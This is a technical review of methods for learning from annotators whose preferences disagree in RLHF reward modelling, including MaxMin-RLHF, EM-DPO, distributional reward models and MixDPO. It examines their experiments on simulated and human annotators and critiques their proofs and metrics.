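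### Opposed instructions

For a larger test, Chakraborty's team used Tulu2-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, and simulated the annotators with GPT-4, which followed one of two opposed instructions. In one version of the test, half the annotators wanted answers that an elementary school pupil could understand, and the other half wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The other versions contrasted concise answers with very informative ones, and friendly, witty answers with unfriendly ones.

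They first trained a single reward model on different mixes of the school-pupil and PhD groups. The table's last column is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training annotators.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy on a test set with the same mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
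| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the drop in accuracy on the minority's choices has already happened when the other group is twice as large. At 10:1, the reward model predicts those choices less accurately than a coin toss. A developer whose test data had the same mix as the training data might not notice the problem, because overall accuracy at 10:1 is about the same as at 1:1.

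Both accuracies are well above 50% at 1:1, although the instructions are opposed. If both groups judged the same test pairs, the model was right for exactly one group whenever they disagreed, so only pairs on which they agreed could raise the sum of the accuracies above 100%. The sum is 137%, so the groups must have agreed on at least 37% of the pairs.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies. They had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging from each group's point of view. The table gives the two groups' win rates.

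| Groups | Max-min policy | Single reward, trained at 1:1 | Single reward, trained at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School pupil / PhD student | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise / informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The fair comparison for the max-min policy is with the single reward trained at 1:1, because the mixture of reward models also learned from evenly split groups. Max-min is ahead for all six groups, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. This is weak evidence that max-min does better on balanced data, since a single win rate over 50 prompts has a standard error of about seven points. Max-min also beats the 10:1 policy by 10 to 15 points for the second group in each row, but that comparison changes the data as well as the method. Neither comparison tests how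 max-min does when one group is small, because its reward models were trained only on evenly split groups.

If the groups disagreed about every answer, each win for one would be a loss for the other, and their win rates in each cell would add up to 100%. They add up to almost exactly that for the 10:1 policy, but to about 108% for the 1:1 policy and between 110% and 118% for max-min. Some of the max-min policy's improvement must therefore have come from qualities that both groups liked, even when one wanted friendly answers and the other unfriendly ones.

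Starting with two reward models, the algorithm had sorted every simulated annotator into the correct group by the fourth iteration. However, the researchers had specified the number of groups, made them equally large and given all members of a group the same instruction. Real annotators who broadly agree would still differ in many ways.

### When the worst-off group is small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) repeats the film-review experiment with minorities of 1% to 20%, the case that the Tulu2-7B test left out. It finds that the max-min policy serves the minority worse as the minority's share shrinks. The two groups' scores are close only when the minority reaches about 20%.

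MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group, so the error in a group's estimated tastes shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from group $u$. A group with 1% of the data has about ten times the error it would have with all of it. A small group's comparisons may also hardly vary in some features, which leaves its tastes for those features almost undetermined. The max-min step can then make the policy worse for every group, because it trains the shared policy on the badly estimated model whenever that model gives the lowest reward.

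The remedy, learning common features from everyone's comparisons, amounts to writing the taste vector of group $u$ as

$$\theta_u=B\,w_u.$$

Each of the $K$ columns of the matrix $B$ represents a trait, such as brevity, and $w_u$ contains the group's weights on those traits. A group's own comparisons then only have to determine $K$ weights instead of one number per feature. In a neural network, this adds one shared layer between the language model and each group's separate output.

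The paper also claims that every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows, however small the group. This can't be right, because if the minority contributed a single comparison, even perfect knowledge of the traits wouldn't reveal how the minority weighs them. The proof bounds the sum of the groups' errors, each measured on that group's own comparisons, but the paper then applies this bound to each group's error on the whole dataset. The real advantage for a small group is that the model has fewer numbers to learn about it.

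The 2026 version of *SharedRep-RLHF* acknowledges that annotators' choices don't determine the level of each group's rewards, but argues that a linear reward makes comparisons between groups well defined. Those comparisons still depend on the origin of the features, which is arbitrary. Adding the same vector $c$ to the features of every response leaves the choices unchanged but shifts group $u$'s rewards by $\theta_u\cdot c$, which differs between groups.

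The same problem undermines the paper's estimate of how much data the max-min step needs. The estimate relies on a lemma that the worst-off group is always the one whose own best policy has the highest entropy. Adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off, but it doesn't change any group's best policy or that policy's entropy.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. In a film-review test, the majority's score depended only on brevity, while the minority's gave 70% of the weight to positivity and 30% to brevity. In a test with school mathematics problems, both groups gave 20% of the weight to correct answers. The majority gave the rest to brevity, and the minority to a Socratic style, which reasons through guiding questions. Both methods received the group label for each comparison, so these tests don't measure how well either method sorts annotators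 into groups.

| Minority's share | Film reviews, separate models | Film reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The figures are the minority's average score under each policy. A max-min policy trained on the true scores reached 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for mathematics. For film reviews with a 1% minority, the shared layer closed 44% of the gap between separate models and that policy. For mathematics with a 5% minority, the shared-layer policy's answers beat those of the policy trained on true scores 25% of the time, compared with 5% for separate models.

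The majority's average score also rose in the film test with a 1% minority, from 0.445 to 0.693, even though the majority had supplied 99% of the data. This fits the idea that a badly estimated minority model can make the policy worse for everyone. The gain depends on the measure, though. With a 5% minority, the shared layer raised the majority's average score from 0.567 to 0.670 but lowered its win rate from 34% to 15%.

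In the mathematics test, separate models did better for the minority once its share reached 15%, possibly because a larger group provides enough data for a model to learn its tastes, so forcing it to share traits hurts more than it helps. Group size doesn't explain everything, since the minority's score with separate models was lower at 5% than at 1%, despite five times as much data. That drop may reflect variation between training runs.

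The tests also favoured the shared layer in two ways. The researchers gave the simulated groups a common trait, and in the film test they chose $K=2$ after comparing several values, whereas separate models have no such setting to adjust.

A test with chatbot conversations gave a less favourable result. The minority cared only about helpfulness, while the majority gave 70% of the weight to harmlessness and 30% to helpfulness. The majority was the worst-off group. With a 1% minority, the shared layer raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The shared layer therefore did worse on the max-min objective, which is to help whichever group is worst off, although the paper stresses the minority's gain.

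### Opposed personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues (2025) built a test around their proof that exactly opposite tastes cancel out in anonymous votes. Their simulated annotators chose between phrases such as "act wild and crazy", each of which counts for or against one of five personality traits. They planted three types:

| Type | Share | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
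|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 30% | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2.5 |
| P2 | 30% | −3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| P3 | 40% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

P2 is the exact opposite of P1. Each annotator made a single choice, from either two phrases or three. The team then trained the language model Mistral 7B in several ways. Plain direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained one policy on all the choices, while EM-DPO estimated the annotators' types and trained a policy for each. A simpler method grouped annotators by the text they chose and trained a policy on each group. For comparison, the team trained policies on data labelled with the true types.

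For each type, the next table gives the accuracy of whichever trained policy suits that type best.

| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Grouping by chosen text, three options | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Grouping by chosen text, two options | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
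| Plain DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Plain DPO predicts P3's choices better than any other method that doesn't know the types. The reason is that P1 and P2 cancel out. If $t$ is P1's score gap on some pair and $s$ is P3's, the share of votes for the first phrase is

$$0.3\,\sigma(t)+0.3\,\sigma(-t)+0.4\,\sigma(s)=0.3+0.4\,\sigma(s).$$

The pooled votes therefore always favour the phrase P3 prefers, although P3 makes up less than half the population. They contain no information about what P1 or P2 wants.

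Offering three options raised EM-DPO's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points for P1 and 3.4 points for P2. The theory predicts an improvement, but this one is modest and leaves accuracy far below what is possible when the types are known. If each accuracy was measured on the 256 evaluation examples that the team lists, its standard error is about three points. A choice among three options also gives more information than a choice between two, so some improvement would be likely even without the cancellation problem. Grouping by chosen text raised accuracy by about 1.5 points for each of the opposed types.

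An accuracy slightly above 50% for both opposed types doesn't show that a method has found the types. Suppose every annotator chose at random. Grouping them by chosen text could still put those who happened to pick outgoing phrases in one group and those who happened to pick reserved phrases in another. A policy trained on the first group would favour outgoing phrases and suit P1, while the other policy would suit P2. The test scores each type on its best policy, so both accuracies would be above 50% even though the training data contained no types.

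To choose the number of types, the team tried several values on validation data from each known type. They settled on four, one more than the simulated data contained. Accuracy showed no clear trend as the number changed. The score gaps between chosen and rejected phrases either peaked at four types or grew only slightly with more.

### Annotators built from country polls

A more realistic test used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, on subjects such as politics and religion. When a poll asked Mexicans about using the army to fight drug traffickers, 84% were in favour and 13% opposed. A simulated Mexican annotator gave those answers with the same probabilities, and another answer, chosen at random, served as the rejected one. The training data contained 1,500 annotators who answered 32 questions each.

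| Method | Britain (15%) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Grouping by chosen text | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| Plain DPO | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

(The percentages beside the countries are their shares of the annotators.)

EM-DPO beats plain DPO by 2.9 points for Britain, the smallest group, and by 1.3 points for Pakistan. Plain DPO is ahead for Indonesia and Mexico. Averaged over the four countries, plain DPO is only half a point behind EM-DPO and one point behind policies that are given each annotator's country. Annotators in all four countries probably made many of the same choices, which leaves little for a mixture to improve.

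Chidambaram and colleagues put more emphasis on the reward margin, which measures how strongly a policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. EM-DPO's margins were larger than plain DPO's for all four countries, and larger than those of the policies trained with the countries known. The team suggests that EM-DPO found additional structure within countries. But the simulation drew each answer from the country's poll results, so annotators from the same country did not differ in any lasting way. A larger margin can also mean only that a policy is more confident. For Mexico, EM-DPO's average margin was 1.56 and plain DPO's was 1.19, but plain DPO predicted more choices correctly.

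The simulated groups were also simpler than real ones. The poll averages came from real people, but within each country the simulation drew a person's answer to each question independently. A real Mexican who supports using the army may give similar answers to other questions about crime, and the simulation left out such links.

The team then combined each set of policies into one, using their fast approximation to min-max regret. In the country test, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for plain DPO and 3.54 for giving the group policies equal weight. In the personality test, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. These regrets compare the combined policy with the policies that EM-DPO learned for its groups. In the personality test, EM-DPO used four groups but there were only three planted types, so a low regret means the combined policy is a good compromise between the learned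 policies, but not necessarily between P1, P2 and P3.

### Personas based on real people

Aouad and colleagues used simulated annotators to test the sign estimator, which fits scores to the direction of each vote and ignores the size of the majority. They took 200 personas from a collection of "digital twins", each built from one real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. Earlier research had found that a language model given some of a person's answers could predict the others with about 88% accuracy.

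GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that each persona would prefer one response to the other, for 43,834 pairs of responses from a helpfulness dataset. The team fitted a taste vector with 2,880 entries to each persona's probabilities and treated these vectors as the truth. They then simulated votes and fitted scores to them. Because they knew the true average taste vector, they could compare the estimates with it.

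With 200,000 votes, the ordinary fit was 63 degrees from the true average and the sign estimator was 41 degrees from it. The ordinary fit ranked 12% of response pairs differently from average utility, or roughly 13% by another figure in the same paper. The sign estimator reduced this to 8%. Its proof assumes that tastes are symmetric around their average. The simulated tastes weren't, but the method still helped.

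The angles make both methods look worse than they are in practice. If feature differences were spread evenly in all directions, two taste vectors 63 degrees apart would give opposite rankings for 35% of pairs, and vectors 41 degrees apart would do so for 23%. The actual rates are about a third of these. Much of the angular error must therefore be in features that rarely decide which response is better.

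The personas were also fairly similar to one another. For a random pair of responses, two random personas' choice probabilities differed by 10 percentage points on average. When the team exaggerated the differences between personas, the sign estimator's advantage grew. It is unclear whether real annotators differ more than these personas, because the simulation depends on GPT-4o-mini's predictions of what each person would prefer. The 88% accuracy was for survey answers, and predicting someone's taste in chatbot responses may be harder.

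The team also compared the sign estimator with the sorting algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF. Each simulated annotator judged five pairs. Unlike the sign estimator, the sorting algorithm used information about which judgments came from the same annotator. With two groups, the sorting algorithm came closer to average utility than the ordinary fit did. It did worse with three or five groups, and the sign estimator did better than all three versions.

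Aouad and colleagues suggest that dividing the annotators left too little data for each group, or that the algorithm converged to a poor solution. Assigning each annotator entirely to one group may also have contributed, since each made only five judgments. A latent-class logit with soft assignment, or a mixed logit, would have been a stronger baseline. The comparison also favours the sign estimator because the goal is to recover average utility. The sign estimator can't produce a separate reward model for each group, which a developer would need for personalisation or a max-min policy.

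### Finding groups that aren't there

The two-group model improved on the ordinary fit in the persona test, even though the test used 200 personas, each with its own tastes, and nobody had built two groups into it. A mixture with a few groups can usefully approximate many individual differences, so better results don't show that the groups exist.

A sorting algorithm can also divide annotators who have no lasting differences. Suppose many annotators choose at random between short and long answers. Each judges three pairs, and the analyst asks for two groups. All-or-nothing assignment can put everyone who chose the long answer at least twice in one group and everyone else in the other. The groups are equally large and appear to choose the long answer 75% and 25% of the time. Repeating the procedure changes neither the groups nor these rates. Even with 21 judgments per annotator, the apparent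 rates would be 59% and 41%.

Experiments with planted groups can't reveal this mistake, because the researchers decide in advance that the groups exist. The experiments can still show whether a method recovers a known structure, and a method that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to do better with real people. But the researchers also give every group its own preferences, which leaves out the annotators with no preference whom Saravanan and colleagues consider.

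If the same people in the example judged new pairs, both groups would choose the long answer half the time, which would show that the groups are false. A developer can run the same check on real annotators by grouping them based on some of their judgments and testing whether the groups still differ on the rest.

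## Evidence from human annotators

Researchers can measure persistent disagreement by comparing how often annotators disagree with each other and how often they disagree with their own earlier answers. The difference between the two rates is $\tau/2$, where $\tau$ is the persistent disagreement as Saravanan and colleagues define it.

### How often people repeat a choice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbot answers that draw on personal information from earlier conversations. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past questions, one written with access to their stored memories and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 cases (68%). The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer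 much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

Someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time would repeat a choice at about this rate, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. That is a lot of noise for one person over three days. Some of the changes may have been small, because switching to "about the same" also counted as a change.

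A repeat rate alone can't show whether people differ in their tastes. If each judgment is a choice between two answers, one person's two judgments of the same pair agree with probability $(1+\mu^2+\tau)/2$, so a repeat rate of 68% means that $\mu^2+\tau=0.36$ on average. If everyone has the same tastes, $\tau$ is zero and two different annotators would also disagree 32% of the time. If tastes balance out exactly on every pair, $\mu$ is zero, $\tau$ is 0.36 and two annotators would disagree 50% of the time. The study can't distinguish these cases, because each participant judged answers written around their own memories and nobody else judged the same pairs.

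*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured agreement both within and between annotators, though for ratings of how similar two responses are. Annotators rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order of the responses reversed, and their ratings were highly stable. Correlations between different annotators' ratings were 0.69 for similarity of form but only 0.45 for similarity of meaning. If people repeat their own ratings but match other people's only moderately, they must differ in some lasting way. They may differ in taste, or they may have understood "meaning" differently. Clearer instructions might remove the second kind of disagreement, even though it persists when the same people answer again.

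Ties account for another part of the disagreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a pair equal. Two annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time and preferred opposite ideas 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one saw a tie and the other didn't. If the interface had forced a choice and people without a preference had chosen at random, half of those cases would have become opposite votes, raising apparent opposition from 10% to at least 33%.

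### What annotators disagree about

Public preference datasets used to provide only one judgment or a combined verdict for each pair of responses. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released and analysed the individual judgments behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators, who scored every response from 1 to 5.

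The team counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators preferred different ones and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

To find the causes of divergence, the researchers drew up ten categories from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

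| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
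| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and responses without checking how the same annotators judged other pairs. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. Length probably divided the annotators, but the votes don't show whether those who chose the long answer would do so again or whether their choices about length were noise.

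Even annotators with identical tastes can disagree when a prompt has several valid readings. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response described the server in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. Annotators had to guess which the user wanted. The user would know, and a chatbot could ask them what they meant.

### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and the other on every individual vote. The table shows the models' confidence on new pairs, measured as the average probability they gave to the response they scored higher.

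| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority verdicts | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority verdicts | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators see a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Annotators diverge | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models were about as confident when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. This is unsurprising for models trained on majority verdicts, because a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote give the same label. Training on all votes made the models less confident overall but hardly helped them identify the pairs annotators disagreed on.

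The single-softmax formula doesn't fully explain this failure, because it allows a score gap near zero for divided pairs. The reward models also had to predict from the text how people would vote on pairs they had never seen, and they evidently hadn't learned which differences between responses divide people. But even if they had, they would have given divided pairs the same near-zero gap as ties.

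*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found a similar weakness using 150 response pairs, 25 from each of six datasets. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for the 44 prompts with one correct answer, but at only 0.57 for the 106 prompts with several.

Their remedy keeps a single score for each response. A language model casts ten simulated votes on each training pair. The loss requires a score gap that is larger, by up to one point, the closer the votes are to unanimous. This raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and left it unchanged for the rest. On the 25 pairs from PRISM, it rose from 0.47 to 0.66. The samples are small, and the target was three people's guesses about the public, which may be wrong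 about minorities. Still, the result suggests developers can improve predictions on contested questions without fitting any groups.

### A spread of scores for each response

An earlier proposal gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In the simpler version of distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, response A has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$. The scores of different responses are independent, so

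$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A response that divides people should get a large standard deviation.

The test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The training data didn't label which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses' average scores. It was 0.89 for a model trained only on helpfulness, 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness and 0.53 for one trained on both. The method thus detected the conflict between the criteria without labels. But the two groups of comparisons differed in the instructions annotators received rather than in the kinds of people annotating,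 and inconsistent choices would also lower $r^2$.

The distributions barely changed how well the model predicted choices. It picked the more helpful response 68.4% of the time, compared with 68.2% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. The benefit came from using the distributions to rank responses cautiously. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the ordinary model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. The distributional model did so 31% of the time when ranking responses by their average score, but only 20% when ranking them by the bottom 1% of their distributions. In a second version, which spreads probability over a fixed list of scores, the same change in ranking cut the rate from 32% to 13%.

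This kind of caution can also hurt a minority. A normal distribution is symmetric, so in the Pell Grant example it would model the large benefit to a few students as if it came with an equally large harm to a few others. Ranking by the bottom 1% would then penalize the information the first group needs.

Separate distributions also don't record who prefers what. Suppose half of annotators score a joke 10 and the other half score it 0, and a polished version is worth one point more to everyone. Every annotator prefers the polished version, but if the two scores are treated as independent, it wins only 75% of the time, because a score of 1 from someone who dislikes jokes may be paired with a score of 10 from someone who enjoys them. The distributions don't show that the same people like both versions, so a developer can't use them to sort annotators into types or identify the worst-off group.

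Zhang and colleagues partly address this by letting the two scores be correlated during training. They also use the strength of each preference. The difference between the scores follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A-\mu_B$ and standard deviation

$$s=\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}.$$

An annotator reports a tie if the difference is below 0.5 in either direction, a slight preference if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and a strong preference if it is larger. If the two means are equal and $s=0.3$, the model predicts that 90% of annotators report a tie. If $s=3$ instead, it predicts that 13% report a tie and 31% report a strong preference in each direction. Strength labels can therefore help distinguish indifferent annotators from divided ones, since votes without them would split evenly in both cases.

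This model predicted votes about as well as the best Bradley-Terry model, with an accuracy of 66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref and 68.4% against 68.3% on HelpSteer2. It was better at recognising divided pairs. Given one divided pair and one on which annotators agreed, it identified the divided one 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. Guessing would give 50%, and the Bradley-Terry models scored slightly below that. Some of this advantage may come from the ties and strength labels, which the Bradley-Terry models didn't use.

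### Groups whose weights depend on the prompt

*MiCRo* uses an actual mixture of logits. It adds several sets of scores to a pretrained reward model and trains a small network, the router, to set their weights from the prompt. The weights let one set of scores dominate for coding questions, for example, and another for poetry. In a second stage, the router also reads a description of what the user wants. For each labelled example, training moves each weight $w_k$ towards

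$$w_k'\;\propto\;w_k\,p_k^{1/T},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the $k$-th set of scores gave to the observed choice. At $T=1$ this is Bayes' rule, as in the latent-class logit. The HelpSteer2 test used $T=0.001$, which gives practically all the weight to whichever set of scores predicted the choice best.

Each "group" in these experiments was a quality being rated, not a group of people. HelpSteer2's annotators had rated each response on five qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers turned the ratings for each quality into a separate set of comparisons, pooled the sets and removed the labels, so the same annotators supplied every group. The researchers also dropped training pairs on which all five qualities favoured the same response, which made the groups disagree more. A second dataset, RPR, covers nine qualities, such as humour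 and scientific rigour.

| Test | Single softmax | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 3-billion-parameter model | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| HelpSteer2, 8-billion-parameter model | 74.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| RPR, 3-billion-parameter model | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| RPR, 8-billion-parameter model | 62.2% | 60.6% | 84.4% |
| RPR, after training on 700,000 general comparisons | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

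(The figures are average accuracies over the qualities in each test. The last row uses the smaller model.)

On HelpSteer2, a mixture with fixed weights predicted choices no better than a single softmax. Neither model was given the quality being compared, so each had to make the same prediction for all five qualities. On RPR, the fixed mixture was 12 points ahead of the single softmax with the smaller model but slightly behind in the other two tests.

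*MiCRo* did better than a single softmax in every comparison, but it also had more information. Its router was given a description of the quality being judged and had been trained on 50 labelled examples of each quality. The experiments therefore show that information about what is being judged helps. Showing that the mixture itself helps would require a comparison with a single softmax that is given the same descriptions.

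The paper also offers a proof that one softmax has an irreducible error, relative to a model given the group that cast each vote, when the population is a mixture. In the joke example, the best single softmax has an average loss of 0.693 per vote, compared with 0.435 for a model given each annotator's type. But a mixture that isn't given the type also has a loss of 0.693. The proof concerns the value of information about who is choosing, which a mixture lacks unless something about the annotator or the context reveals it.

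The published bound doesn't capture that value either. It averages each group's choice probability over pairs of responses before comparing the groups. The paper assumes that both responses come independently from the same policy, so each pair is equally likely to appear in either order, and the average is exactly one half for every group. The term meant to measure disagreement is therefore zero, however much the groups disagree.

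### Preferences of different strength

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, borrow the mixed logit but let only one number vary. Ordinary DPO multiplies every score gap by the same constant $\beta$. MixDPO draws it from a distribution:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,(r_A-r_B))\big].$$

The distribution is either lognormal or gamma, and both allow only positive values. Everyone therefore ranks the responses in the same order, as with the reliability factors described earlier, so MixDPO can't represent a minority with opposite tastes. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model the strength of preferences but not their direction. A normal distribution would allow negative values, but a person with a negative $\beta$ would prefer the worse response on every question.

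The gamma version may even reduce the influence of an opposed minority. In this model, a vote against a response with a much higher score most likely comes from someone with a small $\beta$, who hardly cares which response is chosen. As the gap between the scores grows, the effect of such a vote on them levels off at a constant under ordinary DPO, but eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the gap under the gamma version.

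The tests used HH-RLHF and two datasets designed to capture diverse values. PRISM has more than 1,500 annotators, and Community Alignment has 3,196 across several languages, though the tests used only its English data. MixDPO draws a new $\beta$ for each comparison, so it does not account for several judgments coming from the same person.

GPT-4-Turbo compared each policy's answers to 425 test prompts per dataset with the answers the same model gave before preference training. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained policy's answer.

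| Dataset and model | Ordinary DPO | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

MixDPO was ahead in nine of the twelve comparisons, but only three of these gains, all with Pythia, were statistically significant. The gamma version's large losses on HH-RLHF were also significant. The gains on PRISM may also be smaller than they look. Fuller results in the same paper put ordinary DPO at 58.7% for Pythia instead of 51.1%, which reduces the lognormal version's lead from 8.5 points to 2.3 and the gamma version's from 11.2 to 5.3. In those results, a lognormal distribution fixed in advance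 reached 63.5%, while one learned from the data reached 61.0%, so learning how strength varies may not explain the improvement.

An automated judge is also a poor guide to whether a policy serves people who disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge picked a winner for 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators' preferences diverged, about as often as for pairs on which they agreed (73%).

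For smaller groups, Imai and colleagues report preference margins, which measure how much more probable a policy makes the chosen response than the rejected one. Under ordinary DPO, annotators from less common education groups tended to have smaller margins on both PRISM and Community Alignment. With Pythia on PRISM, MixDPO raised the average margin across groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. As in the simulated country test, larger margins may only mean that the policy is more confident. If training lowers the typical $\beta$, the policy needs larger margins to fit the same votes, so they grow even if it ranks no more pairs correctly. The share of pairs ranked correctly for each group would be a better measure.

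### The case for one softmax

A single set of scores can predict the choices of people outside the training data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fitted a logistic model with one weight for each of about twelve features, such as format and the relevance of the memories used, and applied the same weights to everyone. On participants who were not in the training set, the model predicted 72.8% of 291 clear preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked to judge directly.

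The room for improvement may be fairly small. When participants called one answer much better, they preferred the same answer three days later 74% of the time. At that consistency, even a model given everyone's exact choice probabilities would be right only 74% to 85% of the time. The lower figure applies if people are certain about some pairs and guess on the rest, and the higher if they are equally consistent on every pair. These limits are based on ten people, with a switch to "about the same" counted as a change of mind, so the true ceiling could be higher. The features also took each user's memories into account, so the model's inputs were personal even though its weights were not.

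Some splits that look like differences between people are differences between responses. With ordinary instructions for using memories, participants preferred the answer with memories 39% of the time and the one without them 42% of the time, and called the rest ties. Their preference depended on which model wrote the answers. They preferred the personalised answer by 48% to 37% when Claude Opus 5 wrote both, and the other answer by 60% to 31% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. A single softmax that takes the responses as input can represent this pattern without dividing annotators into groups.

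About a fifth of the diverging pairs in *Diverging Preferences* involved prompts with several valid readings. A mixture might treat these readings as lasting types of annotator, although the same person could read the next prompt differently. Asking the user what they meant, or having people judge answers to their own prompts, addresses the ambiguity directly.

One softmax is also simpler because the developer doesn't have to choose the number of groups, check that they exist, or divide the data among separate models, which performed poorly for small groups in the simulated tests.

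The weakness of this argument is that it relies on average accuracy. Suppose 5% of annotators want the opposite of what everyone else wants on a fifth of all questions. A single softmax could get every one of those judgments wrong, and correcting them all would raise overall accuracy by only one percentage point. In a test with 500 judgments, the standard error of the accuracy is about two points. The small average gains in these studies are therefore compatible with either a large benefit to a minority or no benefit at all. To tell which, researchers would have to fit both models to some of each annotator's judgments, predict the rest, and report accuracy separately for the annotators who most often disagree with the majority.
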